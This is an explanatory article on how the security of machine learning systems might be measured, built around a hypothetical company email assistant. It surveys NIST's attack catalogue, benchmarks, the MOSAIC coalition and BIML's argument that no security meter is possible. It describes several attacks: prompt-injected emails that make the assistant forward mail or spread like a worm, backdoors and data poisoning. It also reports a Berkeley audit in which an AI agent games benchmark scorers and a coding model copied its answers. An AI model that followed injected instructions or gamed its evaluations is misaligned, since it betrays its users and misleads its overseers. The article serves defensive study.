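# Measurement standards for machine learning security: the case for them, what they must capture, and the work of NIST, OWASP, SANS and CoSAI

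## What it means to measure the security of a machine learning system

Machine learning security is the part of computer security that deals with deliberate attempts to make systems trained on data fail, leak information or serve an attacker. These systems include spam filters, face recognition, chatbots and the newer "agents", which use a language model to carry out tasks. A measurement standard would be an agreed way to determine how secure one of these systems is and whether it is more secure than a rival product. No such standard exists. Security organisations have published catalogues of attacks, lists of requirements and scoring schemes, but they have not agreed on what to measure.

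### An email assistant

A machine learning (ML) system is a trained model together with its data, software, tools, permissions and users. One example is an assistant that a company gives its staff for handling email. It reads and summarises incoming mail, including mail from strangers, drafts replies and can send messages on the user's behalf. Its central component is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Ordinary software fetches the mail and pastes it into the prompt, which is the text the model receives, below the developer's standing instructions. The mail account lets the assistant search, forward and send messages, and the user supplies a contact list and years of old messages.

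*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the attacks on such systems for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An attacker could use several of them against the assistant.

One point of attack is the training data, much of which developers collect from the open web. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and change their pages. Another is the model, which the company that built the assistant probably took from a supplier. A malicious supplier can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger word sets off. Researchers have found backdoors that survive both safety training and fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to a particular job.

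The inputs are the easiest route, since anyone who knows the user's email address can supply them. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence in an incoming email can act as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form.

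How much an attacker gains from a successful attack depends on the tools the model can use. Two of the examples in the NIST catalogue concern assistants that can read and send email. In one, a malicious email makes the model forward certain messages to the attacker's inbox. In the other, it makes the model send similar ones to everyone in the contact list, so the attack spreads like a worm.

The last item is the supply chain, meaning everything the developer took from someone else: code libraries, plug-ins, datasets and, again, the model. An outsider can often audit open-source code line by line, but there may be no equivalent way to audit a model's weights, the huge table of numbers that training produces.

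### The kinds of attack

The catalogue, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, contains much of the field's vocabulary. Five terms are enough to follow most arguments about measurement.

- Evasion means altering an input so that a model gets it wrong, for instance rewording a scam until the spam filter in front of the assistant lets it through.
- Poisoning means tampering with the training, through the data or through the model itself. Researchers showed it against spam classifiers as early as 2008.
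- Privacy attacks extract information that the system holds, such as its training data, details of the model or the user's documents.
- Misuse means getting round the limits that the developer placed on the system's output. The usual tool is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in text the model reads, so that it acts for the attacker.

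These five terms overlap, since some name a technique and others name a goal. The catalogue's index for generative AI lists prompt injection under loss of availability, loss of integrity, loss of privacy and misuse. A resistance rate therefore doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack could do. If a vendor reports that its assistant resists nine prompt injections in ten, the tenth could garble a summary or compromise the user's whole mail archive.

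Vassilev and colleagues also limit their catalogue to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of ML, leaving ordinary break-ins to traditional cybersecurity. For example, a thief who has the user's mail password can steal the user's mail without any of the techniques above.

NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2025 edition, which remains the latest final version, on 9 November 2026. The draft includes a new index of attacks on agents and uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

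### Threat models, controls and assurance

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what resources they have. For the email assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who wants the user's contracts, can only send the user email, and will try for an afternoon. Another threat model might involve a competitor with a copy of the model on its own machines and six months to experiment. An assistant could resist the stranger well and fail completely against the competitor, so nobody can check the claim that "the assistant is secure" unless it specifies a threat model.

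The NIST catalogue has terms for most of this. The stranger has "resource control", the ability to change material that the model will take in while running. Someone who types to the model directly has "query access". The competitor has full, or white-box, knowledge of the system, while an attacker who sees only the normal interface works in a black-box setting. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge but not by budget, though they warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses open to attackers with more time, resources or luck.

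A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that someone can check for. The assistant might ask for confirmation before it writes to a new address, a filter might scan incoming mail for hidden instructions, or the company might require a named employee to read the logs every week. Checking that a control is present is usually much easier than finding out whether it works. For instance, many filters are themselves language models, and Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can defeat them and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

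Assurance is evidence, gathered while designing, building and running a system, that justifies confidence in its security. It can be strong or weak, but it has no unit of measurement. For the assistant, it could include a design review, a record of where the model came from, test results and a log of incidents.

### Metrics, benchmarks, standards and certificates

People often use these four words interchangeably. Suppose a tester sends the assistant 200 emails with hidden instructions and the assistant acts on 14 of them. The resulting attack success rate of 7% is a metric, which is a number with a rule for obtaining it.

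If the tester publishes the 200 emails and the scoring rule so that other people can run the same test on other assistants, the test becomes a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Readers can then compare the 7% with the 11% someone else measured on another assistant. But either figure may not reflect how the assistants would handle emails nobody has written yet. Whether it does is a question of measurement validity, the degree to which a number reflects the property it is said to measure.

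A standard is a document, agreed on by a recognised body or a group of interested parties, that sets out what to do, how to test or which words to use. It need not contain any numbers. The NIST catalogue is nearly all vocabulary and is meant to inform later standards. A benchmark can be popular without anyone having agreed that, say, 7% is good enough, so popularity alone does not make it a standard. Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much risk is acceptable because it depends too heavily on the application.

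A certificate is an assessor's statement that a particular product, organisation or person met a particular standard at a particular time. A buyer has to check which of these it covers, because a company can hold a genuine certificate for how it manages information security while its assistant still follows the instructions in those 14 emails.

### Being good at security and being secure

"AI security benchmark" can mean a test of how well an AI system performs security tasks or a test of how secure the system itself is. Gary McGraw, who has written widely on software security and co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), complains that today's benchmarks tend to measure performance on security tasks and not the security of the systems themselves (Goldman, 2026, *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*).

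The Deception Benchmark from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, measures a model's skill at telling real vulnerabilities from code that looks risky but is safe. It has 14,822 samples in 16 languages and more than 70 categories of weakness, and AWS ran 12 models from five providers on it. The results are useful to a team choosing a code review tool, because every false alarm takes up an engineer's time. But a model could classify all 14,822 samples correctly and still be easy to hijack. The score doesn't show what the model would do if a comment in the code contained an instruction to send the file to a stranger.

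The two properties may well be related, since a model that is good at recognising phishing is probably also better at recognising an injected instruction. But the relationship needs to be tested, and a buyer who reads a high score for skill as a high score for security is assuming that it holds.

McGraw's complaint needs qualifying, because benchmarks for resistance to attack do exist. Vassilev and colleagues list several, including JailbreakBench and HarmBench for jailbreaks, and AgentDojo, which measures how often malicious text in the data that tools return can hijack an agent. AgentDojo addresses the email assistant's problem. Most of the others measure how easily a model can be jailbroken, which is narrower than the security of a product with access to a mail account.

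### Why nobody can read security off like a temperature

Two companies might build their assistants on the same model. The first lets the assistant send mail to anyone, while the second lets it write only drafts, which the user has to send. The tester's 200 emails would fool the model about equally often at both companies, but at the first the assistant would send contracts to outsiders, and at the second somebody would find an odd draft. Vassilev and colleagues gauge security by risk, which combines how far an event threatens a system with how bad the outcome would be. The two assistants differ greatly by that definition.

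Their advice to developers follows the same logic. Since no current defence stops every attack, they suggest treating the model as an untrusted component, assuming that it will sometimes produce malicious output, and setting permissions so that this output can do little harm. These steps make the system more secure without changing the model, so a test of the model alone would not show the improvement. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) classes security as an emergent property of the whole system rather than of any one part.

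A low attack success rate does not show that a system is useful. An assistant that ignored all outside mail would have an attack success rate of zero on the 200 emails, but it would be no use to anyone. For much the same reason, Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to evaluate a new defence on robustness, accuracy and other qualities together. They admit that this makes defences harder to compare, because a new defence may be better on one quality and worse on another.

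Attackers can also make a security measurement out of date. The assistant's security can fall overnight, even if nobody changes the assistant, because someone has found a new way to phrase a malicious email. Cryptographers can partly avoid this problem by proving certain algorithms secure under stated conditions, whatever the attacker thinks of next. Widely used ML algorithms have no comparable proofs, and some mathematical results suggest limits on how well they can be secured. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. Apostol Vassilev, who supervises research on AI security at NIST, told Goldman that no finite set of guardrails (the filters and rules around a model) is robust against every adversarial prompt.

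Vassilev instead proposes aiming for an equilibrium in which new exploits are difficult and costly to find. The natural unit for measuring this would be the attacker's hours or money, and a result of 14 emails out of 200 can't be converted into either. Whatever the unit, a figure for the assistant's security means little unless it is reported with the permissions, the attacker and the date.

### Who writes the guidance

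Five organizations do much of the work on this subject, and all of them attended a meeting on AI security outside Washington in April 2026.

- NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement science and standards, and its guidance on attacks against ML is voluntary and has no legal force.
- OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, which binds nobody unless a customer writes it into a contract.
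- SANS is a private American company that trains and certifies security staff, and employers are free to ignore the guidelines it publishes.
- CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry coalition and open-source project under the standards consortium OASIS Open, with a governing board on which each sponsoring organisation has a vote, and its papers are likewise optional.
- BIML is a small non-profit research laboratory that publishes analysis and has no power to make rules.

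Voluntary guidance can still be influential, and Goldman describes these groups as helping to set the rules that organisations around the world follow. But none of the five can require a private company to say how secure its email assistant is.

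## The case for a common measure, and the case for waiting

Buyers, developers, insurers, regulators and researchers each face a different problem without an agreed measure, and some of these problems require much less agreement to solve than others.

### What goes wrong without one

Suppose a law firm is choosing between two email assistants. One vendor reports that its assistant followed 7% of the malicious instructions in a test, and the other reports 2%. Each vendor wrote its own test emails. The first spent weeks on them, while the second copied well-known examples from the web, which its model had already learned to ignore. The firm buys the second assistant and gets the weaker product. Both vendors reported their results honestly, but the buyer couldn't tell from the two figures that the second test was easier.

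A common test would at least use the same emails for both products, and some large companies want one. NIST asked the public for information on securing AI agents, and the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies. Google asked for benchmarks made for agents. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for an AI vulnerability database like CVE, the public list that gives each known software flaw its own number.

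Developers can get further on their own. A developer who runs the same 200 emails before and after adding a filter learns something without anyone else's agreement. But the results may not be comparable if different firms run the tests. One outside firm might measure 7% before the filter and another 3% after it. If the first counted every instruction the assistant followed, including those that only spoiled a summary, and the second counted only messages that left the company, the whole drop could come from the counting rule, and the developer would ship a filter that might do nothing.

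Insurers and regulators need something they can count and a threshold to apply to it. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the US government's definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Those definitions appear in the federal information security law FISMA and in NIST's own guide to incident response. For example, an assistant might forward contracts to a stranger from a mail account it has permission to use. One company might log that as an incident and another as a malfunction. An insurer that based its prices on past incidents would then charge the first company more for being more candid.

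Setting a security threshold is no easier. Princeton researchers argued in a filing that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%, well beyond today's agents. But reliability describes how often a system fails in ordinary use. An attacker who finds the one email in 100,000 that works can send it repeatedly, so even 99.999% would not be enough as a security threshold. The EU AI Act is law, but the security standard for it is unfinished. In November 2026 the OWASP AI Exchange, an OWASP project that publishes a free guide to securing AI, still described the standard as a draft.

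Researchers have trouble combining their results because they lack a shared definition of what counts as an attack. NIST's catalogue of attacks lists a jailbreak that gets an assistant to write a phishing email under misuse. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes harmful output among the threats it covers, as a failure of content safety. CoSAI's founding charter (2024) leaves phishing content out of the project's scope. Two teams could therefore test the same ten assistants and report very different numbers of successful attacks, only because one of them counted jailbreaks. The average of their results would not be meaningful.

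### The Arlington forum

On 21 April 2026, many of the people who write AI security guidance attended an invitation-only meeting in Arlington, Virginia, co-hosted by the AI Exchange and SANS. Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange and is chief AI officer at Software Improvement Group, led the session. The participants agreed to coordinate under the name MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination).

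The founders are NIST, SANS, CoSAI, BIML, OWASP and two American non-profits that publish security guidance, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) and the Center for Internet Security (CIS). MOSAIC counts eight founding initiatives, because two OWASP projects joined separately. Journalists, academics and officials also attended, along with people from the International Telecommunication Union and the Aspen Institute.

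The SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes the problem as fragmentation: a practitioner can open ten documents from ten respected bodies and find ten definitions of "AI risk". Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer at SANS, said that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. Goldman, who sat in on the discussion, listed some more basic questions that remained unsettled: what it means to measure whether an AI system is secure, whether the answer should differ between a model and a third-party tool, and whether guidance should focus on capabilities or outcomes.

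The founders' first steps leave those questions open. They agreed to settle common definitions of safety, security and risk, to write operating principles, including rules for admitting new members, and to share plans on GitHub, a website for collaborating on code and documents. Every participant stays independent. These steps coordinate guidance and vocabulary but are not a measure of security, and the founders did not present them as one. Van der Veer described the job as connecting existing frameworks.

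The AI Exchange also introduced a shared taxonomy built on OpenCRE (Open Common Requirement Enumeration), a catalogue that links each common security requirement to the sections of various standards that deal with it. Someone building the email assistant could look up limits on what a program may do, for example, and go straight to the relevant passages.

That saves work, but a link to a requirement contains no test result. One assistant might have firm limits on whom it can write to, while another might ignore its limits after reading a well-phrased email. OpenCRE would send the developers of both to the same passages.

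### What MOSAIC has done since

Van der Veer (2026) made modest claims for MOSAIC in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, his 7 May message to OWASP's board. He described it as a platform, not a new body. At worst, it would be a map of a few initiatives in a standard format, plus some issues to align on, such as terminology; at best, many organisations would speak with one voice. He also asked the board to hurry the paperwork, because he didn't want another founder to set up a rival GitHub repository.

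Eleven days later, the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) promised that working groups would start at once and work first on terminology and on aligning existing guidance. MOSAIC's *Roadmap* lists shared definitions as work in progress, along with an "initiative card", a common template for describing each initiative. NIST is the convenor for the first technical topic, agentic identity, which is roughly the question of which agent is acting and on whose authority.

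The roadmap's first milestone was a charter, due on 1 August 2026, that would turn the personal commitments made in Arlington into institutional ones. In June the project's repository, OWASP's *MOSAIC*, had no published releases. It is unclear whether the founders met the August date. After the charter, the roadmap calls for more members and more alignment but does not include a measure of security.

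Meanwhile the founders kept publishing separately. In September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of its Top 10 risks for applications built on language models and a new Agent Control Standard. CoSAI then published a second version of its guidance on the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, and in October it published a maturity model for checking where models and their components come from. Outside MOSAIC, more than 120 technology organisations in an Nvidia-led alliance proposed a scheme for sharing findings about AI agent failures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

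Some of this new guidance is useful because agents are new and older guidance doesn't cover them well, but a practitioner who had ten documents to read in April had more by October.

### Does fragmentation cause breaches?

To support its case for MOSAIC, SANS cited two figures from its workforce survey: 60% of organisations say their teams lack the skills to defend against current threats, and 27% report breaches directly linked to those gaps. In the next sentence it concluded that the cost of fragmentation "shows up as real incidents".

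The survey behind both figures asked 947 people about cybersecurity staffing in general, so neither figure measures fragmentation. The SANS Institute ran it with its certification arm, GIAC, and reported the results in *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026). The 60% comes from a question that made respondents choose which was their greater challenge, a gap in the current team's skills or an inability to hire enough people. A company with a small skills gap and no vacancies would presumably choose the first. When SANS asked how big the gap was, 48% of respondents called it moderate or worse, 33% called it minor and 19% said they had none.

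The 27% is the share of respondents who selected "experienced breach" from a list of effects of skills gaps, from which they could select more than one. It reflects what respondents believe caused their breaches. They may well be right, but SANS gives no breach rate for fully skilled teams for comparison, and the question was not specifically about AI systems.

The respondents didn't blame conflicting standards either, though they had little chance to. When SANS asked for the main obstacle to closing the skills gap, 36% chose budget, 21% chose time and 17% chose a lack of qualified candidates. Conflicting guidance was not an option, so anyone who thought it was the main obstacle would have had to choose "other", which got 2%.

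Conflicting guidance may still waste time, which these teams say they are short of. Lee's remark about the students is better evidence for this than either percentage because it concerns conflicting guidance, but it is an anecdote from an executive at a company that sells security training. Researchers could test this directly by timing security teams as they work out which guidance applies to one product, with and without a map such as OpenCRE, and then checking what they missed.

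Nobody in this debate has yet counted the breaches that conflicting guidance caused, so the case for a common measure has to rest on the failures that organizations like the law firm would run into.

### The case for waiting

People who would rather wait can agree that all of those failures are real. They can still argue that a bad common measure would do more harm than none, and that any measure the field adopted now would probably be bad.

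The field hasn't settled what to measure and is still listing its research gaps, so it is in a poor position to choose a unit of measurement. On 20 and 21 April, while the founders of MOSAIC were gathering in Arlington, researchers were meeting in Washington to discuss the same subject. The agenda of the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) included one session on defining "AI security", including how it differs from traditional cybersecurity and AI safety, and another on how to assess and benchmark it. D'Amico (2026) reported in *Securing AI Systems* that the meeting will feed into a paper on research priorities and gaps.

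Choosing a measure too early could also push better ones aside. Vassilev, the NIST researcher, told Goldman that companies should be ready to recover quickly from successful attacks. A test with 200 malicious emails doesn't measure recovery. If a standard made the attack success rate the official measure, buyers would compare products on that rate, and a vendor that had spent its money on fast recovery would have no official measure of it to show them.

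Organisations adopt a standard quickly once it is in regulations. The SANS survey is better evidence for this than for the harm caused by fragmentation. The share of organisations using either of two frameworks that define cybersecurity jobs, the American NICE and the European ECSF, rose from 46% to 56% in a year. SANS links the rise to regulation and thinks ECSF benefits from its place in European directives. This is a correlation, and a job description is much easier to adopt than a security test. Still, if regulators referred to a weak measure of AI security, companies would probably adopt that too, and contracts and training courses would come to depend on it.

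A common measure also gives vendors an incentive to optimise for the score. Under what economists call Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop working once people treat it as a target. The second vendor could train its filter on the 200 published emails and cut its attack success rate to zero within a week, but reworded emails might still get through as often as before. The engineers could have spent that week tightening the assistant's permissions instead, so the product might end up less secure than if nobody had published a test.

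A misleading figure can also change how people use a product. A law firm that doesn't know how secure its assistant is will probably be careful and might let it write only drafts. If the same firm sees an official score of zero successful attacks, it may let the assistant send mail unattended.

The last objection is that a common measure would be one more document. Cisco, for example, describes NIST's catalogue, OWASP's Top 10s and MITRE ATLAS (a public knowledge base of attacks on AI) as valuable but says each covers only part of the subject, and then adds its own framework. CoSAI's founders also started their coalition in 2024 because they thought existing guidance was inconsistent. In 2025 OWASP and the CSA joined its technical steering committee, which CoSAI (2025) presented as a way to keep the groups' efforts aligned. Less than a year later, the same organisations founded MOSAIC in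 Arlington for much the same purpose.

McGraw, of BIML, urges calm. He told Goldman that nobody had to panic when software spread around the world in the 1990s, and that the lessons of that period can carry over to machine learning. BIML's report goes further and argues that a security meter is impossible.

### What the other side can reply

Most of these objections apply to a single score with a pass mark, which is roughly what an insurer or regulator would want. The case for waiting is strong for that kind of measure. It is much weaker for smaller agreements, such as a shared rule for what counts as a successful attack, which is all that the developer with two conflicting test reports needed.

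Waiting also leaves buyers to interpret the scores that vendors already publish. A benchmark can become the usual measure just because it came first and was free to download. The industry would then get the poor proxy that the sceptics fear, without a standards body having examined it.

A standard doesn't have to be permanent, either. OWASP has issued its Top 10 for language model applications in editions for 2023/24, 2025 and 2026, and NIST is taking comments on a draft successor to its 2025 catalogue. A measure could be revised in the same way, and each edition could include new test emails that vendors had not seen, which would make it harder to train for the test.

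Versions make scores harder to compare, though, and they create extra work. If an assistant scores 7% on one edition and 12% on the next, it may have become less secure or the emails may have become harder. To find out, someone has to run the same assistant on both editions. Someone also has to write the new emails and keep them secret, and a customer's contract may go on citing the old edition for years. A list of risks is easier to replace, because nobody needs to calculate a change in score from one year's list to the next.

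The founders of MOSAIC have in effect chosen to start with definitions. This takes few resources, is easy to reverse, and would be useful even if no measure followed. With an agreed line between safety and security, the two research teams would at least know whether to count the phishing email. "Benchmark" would also benefit from an agreed definition. AI researchers use it for a test with a score, while the CIS Benchmarks are recommendations for configuring computer systems securely, so two founders of MOSAIC could agree to "benchmark" an assistant and then do quite different things.

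Connecting documents also partly answers the complaint that there are too many of them. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 existing frameworks. A company can use it to see which controls are relevant to a given risk without learning a new set of requirements. The AI Exchange, another OWASP project, offers a similar map through its work on OpenCRE, but neither map shows a company how well its controls work.

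Van der Veer argues for moving quickly because AI has sped up the search for weaknesses. He told Goldman that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos can find them faster and at scale, often before developers know about them, which shifts the balance towards attackers. That makes waiting riskier, because companies are already connecting assistants to their mail and files. But the same systems could also make any published set of test emails out of date sooner, which strengthens the concern about fixing a measure too early. Agreed definitions would last longer, because a new attack doesn't change what "incident" means.

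## The view that no meter is possible and that process should be measured

In *No Security Meter for AI*, published on 13 May 2026, Gary McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) argue that no instrument will ever measure how secure an AI system is. They think organisations can usefully measure the work they put into securing their systems instead, as some software companies have done since 2009.

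The security writer Bruce Schneier called it a "good report" and reprinted its executive summary (Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*). The summary is less gloomy than the title. It says the kind of measurement that software security arrived at will "probably" work for AI, but warns that even this won't produce a meter, so everyone will have to stay vigilant.

### The argument against a meter

BIML's first complaint is that publishing a benchmark contaminates it. Even if nobody cheats, the test and its answers can end up in the next model's training data, and that model's score then partly reflects memorized answers.

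The second complaint is that benchmarks tend to measure narrow performance rather than actual capability. In its newsletter, BIML calls today's security benchmarks "Halloween costumes in a security theater".

The third step concerns security, which BIML regards as an emergent property of a whole system. The email assistant could do little harm if it could only read strangers' mail, only search the archive or only send messages. With all three abilities, it can follow instructions in a stranger's email to find a contract and send it to an outsider. Someone who tested each part separately might find nothing wrong.

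This is a good reason to distrust a test of the model alone, but it doesn't rule out a meter. Temperature is also an emergent property, since a single molecule doesn't have one, and thermometers can measure it. If security emerges from the whole assistant, a tester could try to measure it as a whole.

McGraw made a better argument on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, his interview series. He has long called tools that find bugs "badness-ometers", because they can show how bad things are but a reading of zero means almost nothing. If the email assistant follows 14 malicious emails out of 200, it has a problem. If it follows none, it may be secure, or the tester may not have thought of the right email. On a thermometer, by contrast, zero degrees is as informative as thirty. McGraw puts most current AI evaluations in the same category as the bug-finding tools, along with reports from red teams,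 the testers who play the attacker.

Badness-ometers are still useful under this argument. A law firm could reject an assistant that followed 80 of the 200 emails, even if it didn't believe that a score of zero would prove anything. McGraw's guest, Gadi Evron, who runs an AI security start-up, didn't know whether a real security meter would ever exist, but thought a badness-ometer might help security chiefs who don't have time to wait for one. Evron added that the field doesn't yet know what it is measuring, and McGraw replied that it was too early to tell, which is a more cautious position than the report's.

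### The Berkeley study

BIML's newsletter cites one piece of research against benchmarks. It says a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents allow "near-perfect scores without completing even a single task". *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports scores of 100% on six, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on OSWorld, which tests how well an agent operates a desktop computer, so "near-perfect" is accurate for seven of the eight.

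In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a larger Berkeley audit of ten benchmarks. They built BenchJack, a program that directs an AI coding agent to work out how a benchmark calculates its score, look for known kinds of flaw, and construct an entry that earns the points without doing the work. Each entry had to go through the benchmark's official route and could use only what an ordinary agent can see and do. The entries got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, and the audit found 219 separate flaws.

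Many of the flaws would be familiar to a security engineer. For example, SWE-bench Verified has an agent fix real bugs, then runs tests on the result. The tests ran in an environment the agent could alter, and the scorer accepted their output without checking it. Other benchmarks left the answers where the agent could access them. A few used a language model as the grader, which made the grading vulnerable to prompt injection.

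Some models already exploit such flaws without BenchJack. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose makers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the history of the software it was supposed to repair. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a separate review by ddkang, also covered ten agent benchmarks and found shortcuts or impossible tasks in seven.

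All ten Berkeley benchmarks test what an agent can do rather than how well it resists attack, but the result also applies to security tests that share the same machinery. If a tester asks a language model to judge whether the assistant leaked a contract by reading the assistant's own account of its day, a misleading account could fool the model, as in the Berkeley audit. The same trick fails if the tester instead checks the mail server's records, which the assistant can't edit.

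An agent that can't fix bugs has to fake success to get a high score, but an assistant that ignores all outside mail gets a perfect score for resistance even when the scoring has no flaws. A security benchmark could therefore pass every check that Wang and colleagues propose and still give a useless product a top score.

The study also does not directly support BIML's point about contamination. Wang and colleagues built their exploits without relying on contamination, so the flaws they found would exist even if no model had ever seen the tests. Researchers have documented contamination elsewhere, but it is a separate problem with its own remedies, such as keeping the questions secret.

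Repairs worked on some benchmarks. After one round of patches, the original exploits stopped working almost everywhere. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, it found new exploits, and the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. The others had riskier designs that a patch can't undo, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

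Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers must build security in from the start, as McGraw has argued about ordinary software since the 1990s. Their study therefore supports BIML's belief in good design more than its claim that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken".

### From breaking programs to counting activities

BIML compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998. In 1998 the industry talked mostly about penetration testing and buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker overwrite a program's memory by sending it more data than it has room for. In 2026, BIML complains, most security people are still talking about prompt injection and red teaming. The summary describes how software security moved on, and the publications in McGraw's CV (2026) help date the steps.

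Software security testing began with penetration testing, in which an outsider attacks the finished program without seeing its code and the developers patch the holes found. In 1997 McGraw argued in a conference paper that the industry should scrap "penetrate-and-patch" and test for security during development. A hole found after release costs more to fix, and the testers may have missed others near it.

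The next step was to read the code. In 2000 McGraw, John Viega and colleagues published ITS4, a tool that scans C and C++ code for security vulnerabilities. A scanner checks every line, including those an outside tester never triggers, but it can't easily detect design flaws. The email assistant's design might pass strangers' text to a component that can send mail, even if its code has no bugs.

Architectural risk analysis looks for that kind of mistake. Analysts map the parts of a system and what passes between them, then ask what an attacker could do at each point and how much damage it would do. McGraw and Denis Verdon published an article on risk analysis in software design in 2004, and McGraw published the book *Software Security* in 2006.

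None of these methods lets a company tell whether it is doing enough of them. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), first published in 2009, was meant to help. It records what companies actually do about software security so that each can compare itself with the rest.

McGraw took part in this history, which ends with BSIMM. He co-wrote the first edition and worked on it until the ninth. In 1996 he had also co-written a paper on defining "an adaptive software security metric", which suggests that he was once more hopeful about a meter. Someone else might put less emphasis on new methods replacing old ones, because the older methods are still in use. Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023) found that 88% of the firms it covered hired outside penetration testers and 86% used automated code review tools.

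### How BSIMM works

BSIMM began in 2008 with interviews at nine companies. Its basic unit is the activity, something a firm's security staff do or help others do, such as making code review mandatory for all projects. The current model groups 128 activities into twelve practices, such as training, code review and penetration testing, and groups the practices into four domains.

*Exploring the Shift*, a paper co-written by one of the assessors, describes how the assessors gather their data. They hold about 20 interviews at a firm, mostly in person, and decide whether it performs each activity well enough to receive credit. They compare their decisions with those made at other firms to keep the standard consistent. Weir, Migues and colleagues (2021) report that an assessment takes about a month of one consultant's time.

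Synopsys' *BSIMM8 Study Reinforces Benchmarking as a Critical Exercise in Early Stages* (2017) explains that each observed activity earned one point, and the score was the total. Mandatory code review for every project therefore counted as much as a web page where developers could look up security advice.

BSIMM also sorts activities into three levels that reflect how often assessors see them, not how well they protect anyone. For the 2023 edition, Black Duck moved several activities to different levels because more firms had adopted them. An activity can therefore leave the top level just because it has become more common.

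The firm gets a written report, a scorecard that compares it with other firms activity by activity, and a chart of where it is ahead and behind. Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* reproduces the scorecard for the fifteenth edition, which covered 121 firms. The most common scores were between 31 and 40 out of 128, so a typical participant does less than a third of the listed activities. Firms with older security programmes generally scored higher.

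Black Duck (2026) says the latest edition, BSIMM16, covers 111 organisations with 223,700 developers and about 91,200 applications. The sample has shrunk from 130 firms in 2023, although membership changes every year and Black Duck drops firms whose data is out of date. This is the first edition to leave the model's structure unchanged.

Black Duck's BSIMM16 presents AI as the main force changing security programmes, but two of its three headline examples concern AI-written code. More firms now rank the risks of such code before deploying it, and more write special rules for reviewing it. The third example is a 10% rise in teams that gather intelligence on new AI vulnerabilities. A company could do well on the first two without ever checking whether its email assistant follows instructions from strangers.

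### What BIML proposes for AI

BIML has already applied architectural risk analysis to machine learning. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) identified 78 security risks using a generic model of the machine learning process. In January 2024 BIML adapted the analysis to large language models and listed 81 risks.

A company can work through the lists while it can still change the design. For the email assistant, an analyst would ask whether each risk applies, how bad the result would be, and what the company could do about it. The company might decide to remove the assistant's permission to send mail.

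But a company can't work through the whole list on its own. Dark Reading (2024) reported that more than a quarter of the 81 risks come from a lack of visibility into the model. In *Socks, Crocs, and AI Security*, Atkinson and Harper count 23 risks inside the black box, all controlled by the company that supplies the model. The maker of the email assistant probably doesn't know how its supplier collected or cleaned the training data. To address this, BIML called on regulators to deal with black-box models before the products built on them, in a statement carried by Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*.

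BIML also urges companies to clean up their "WHAT piles", a term that neither the summary nor the newsletter defines. It probably refers to training data. McGraw asked Evron about datasets of a trillion tokens (fragments of text) that nobody fully controls and that an attacker might poison for a few thousand dollars. BIML also worries about "recursive pollution", the training of new models on text that older models wrote. If the term does mean training data, cleaning up would mean finding out where the data came from and removing what doesn't belong. The supplier would have to do most of that work too.

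The obvious next step would be a BSIMM for AI, which would require enough firms with established practices to observe. On another episode of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, McGraw asked Phil Venables, former security chief of Goldman Sachs and of Google Cloud, whether such firms exist yet. Venables thought the field was probably "on the cusp" and suggested BIML as a place to develop a BSIMM for AI. He said banks are ahead because they already had teams that check mathematical models, but even there several teams share the work. Few other companies are as well organised, so an assessor might have trouble finding the right people to interview.

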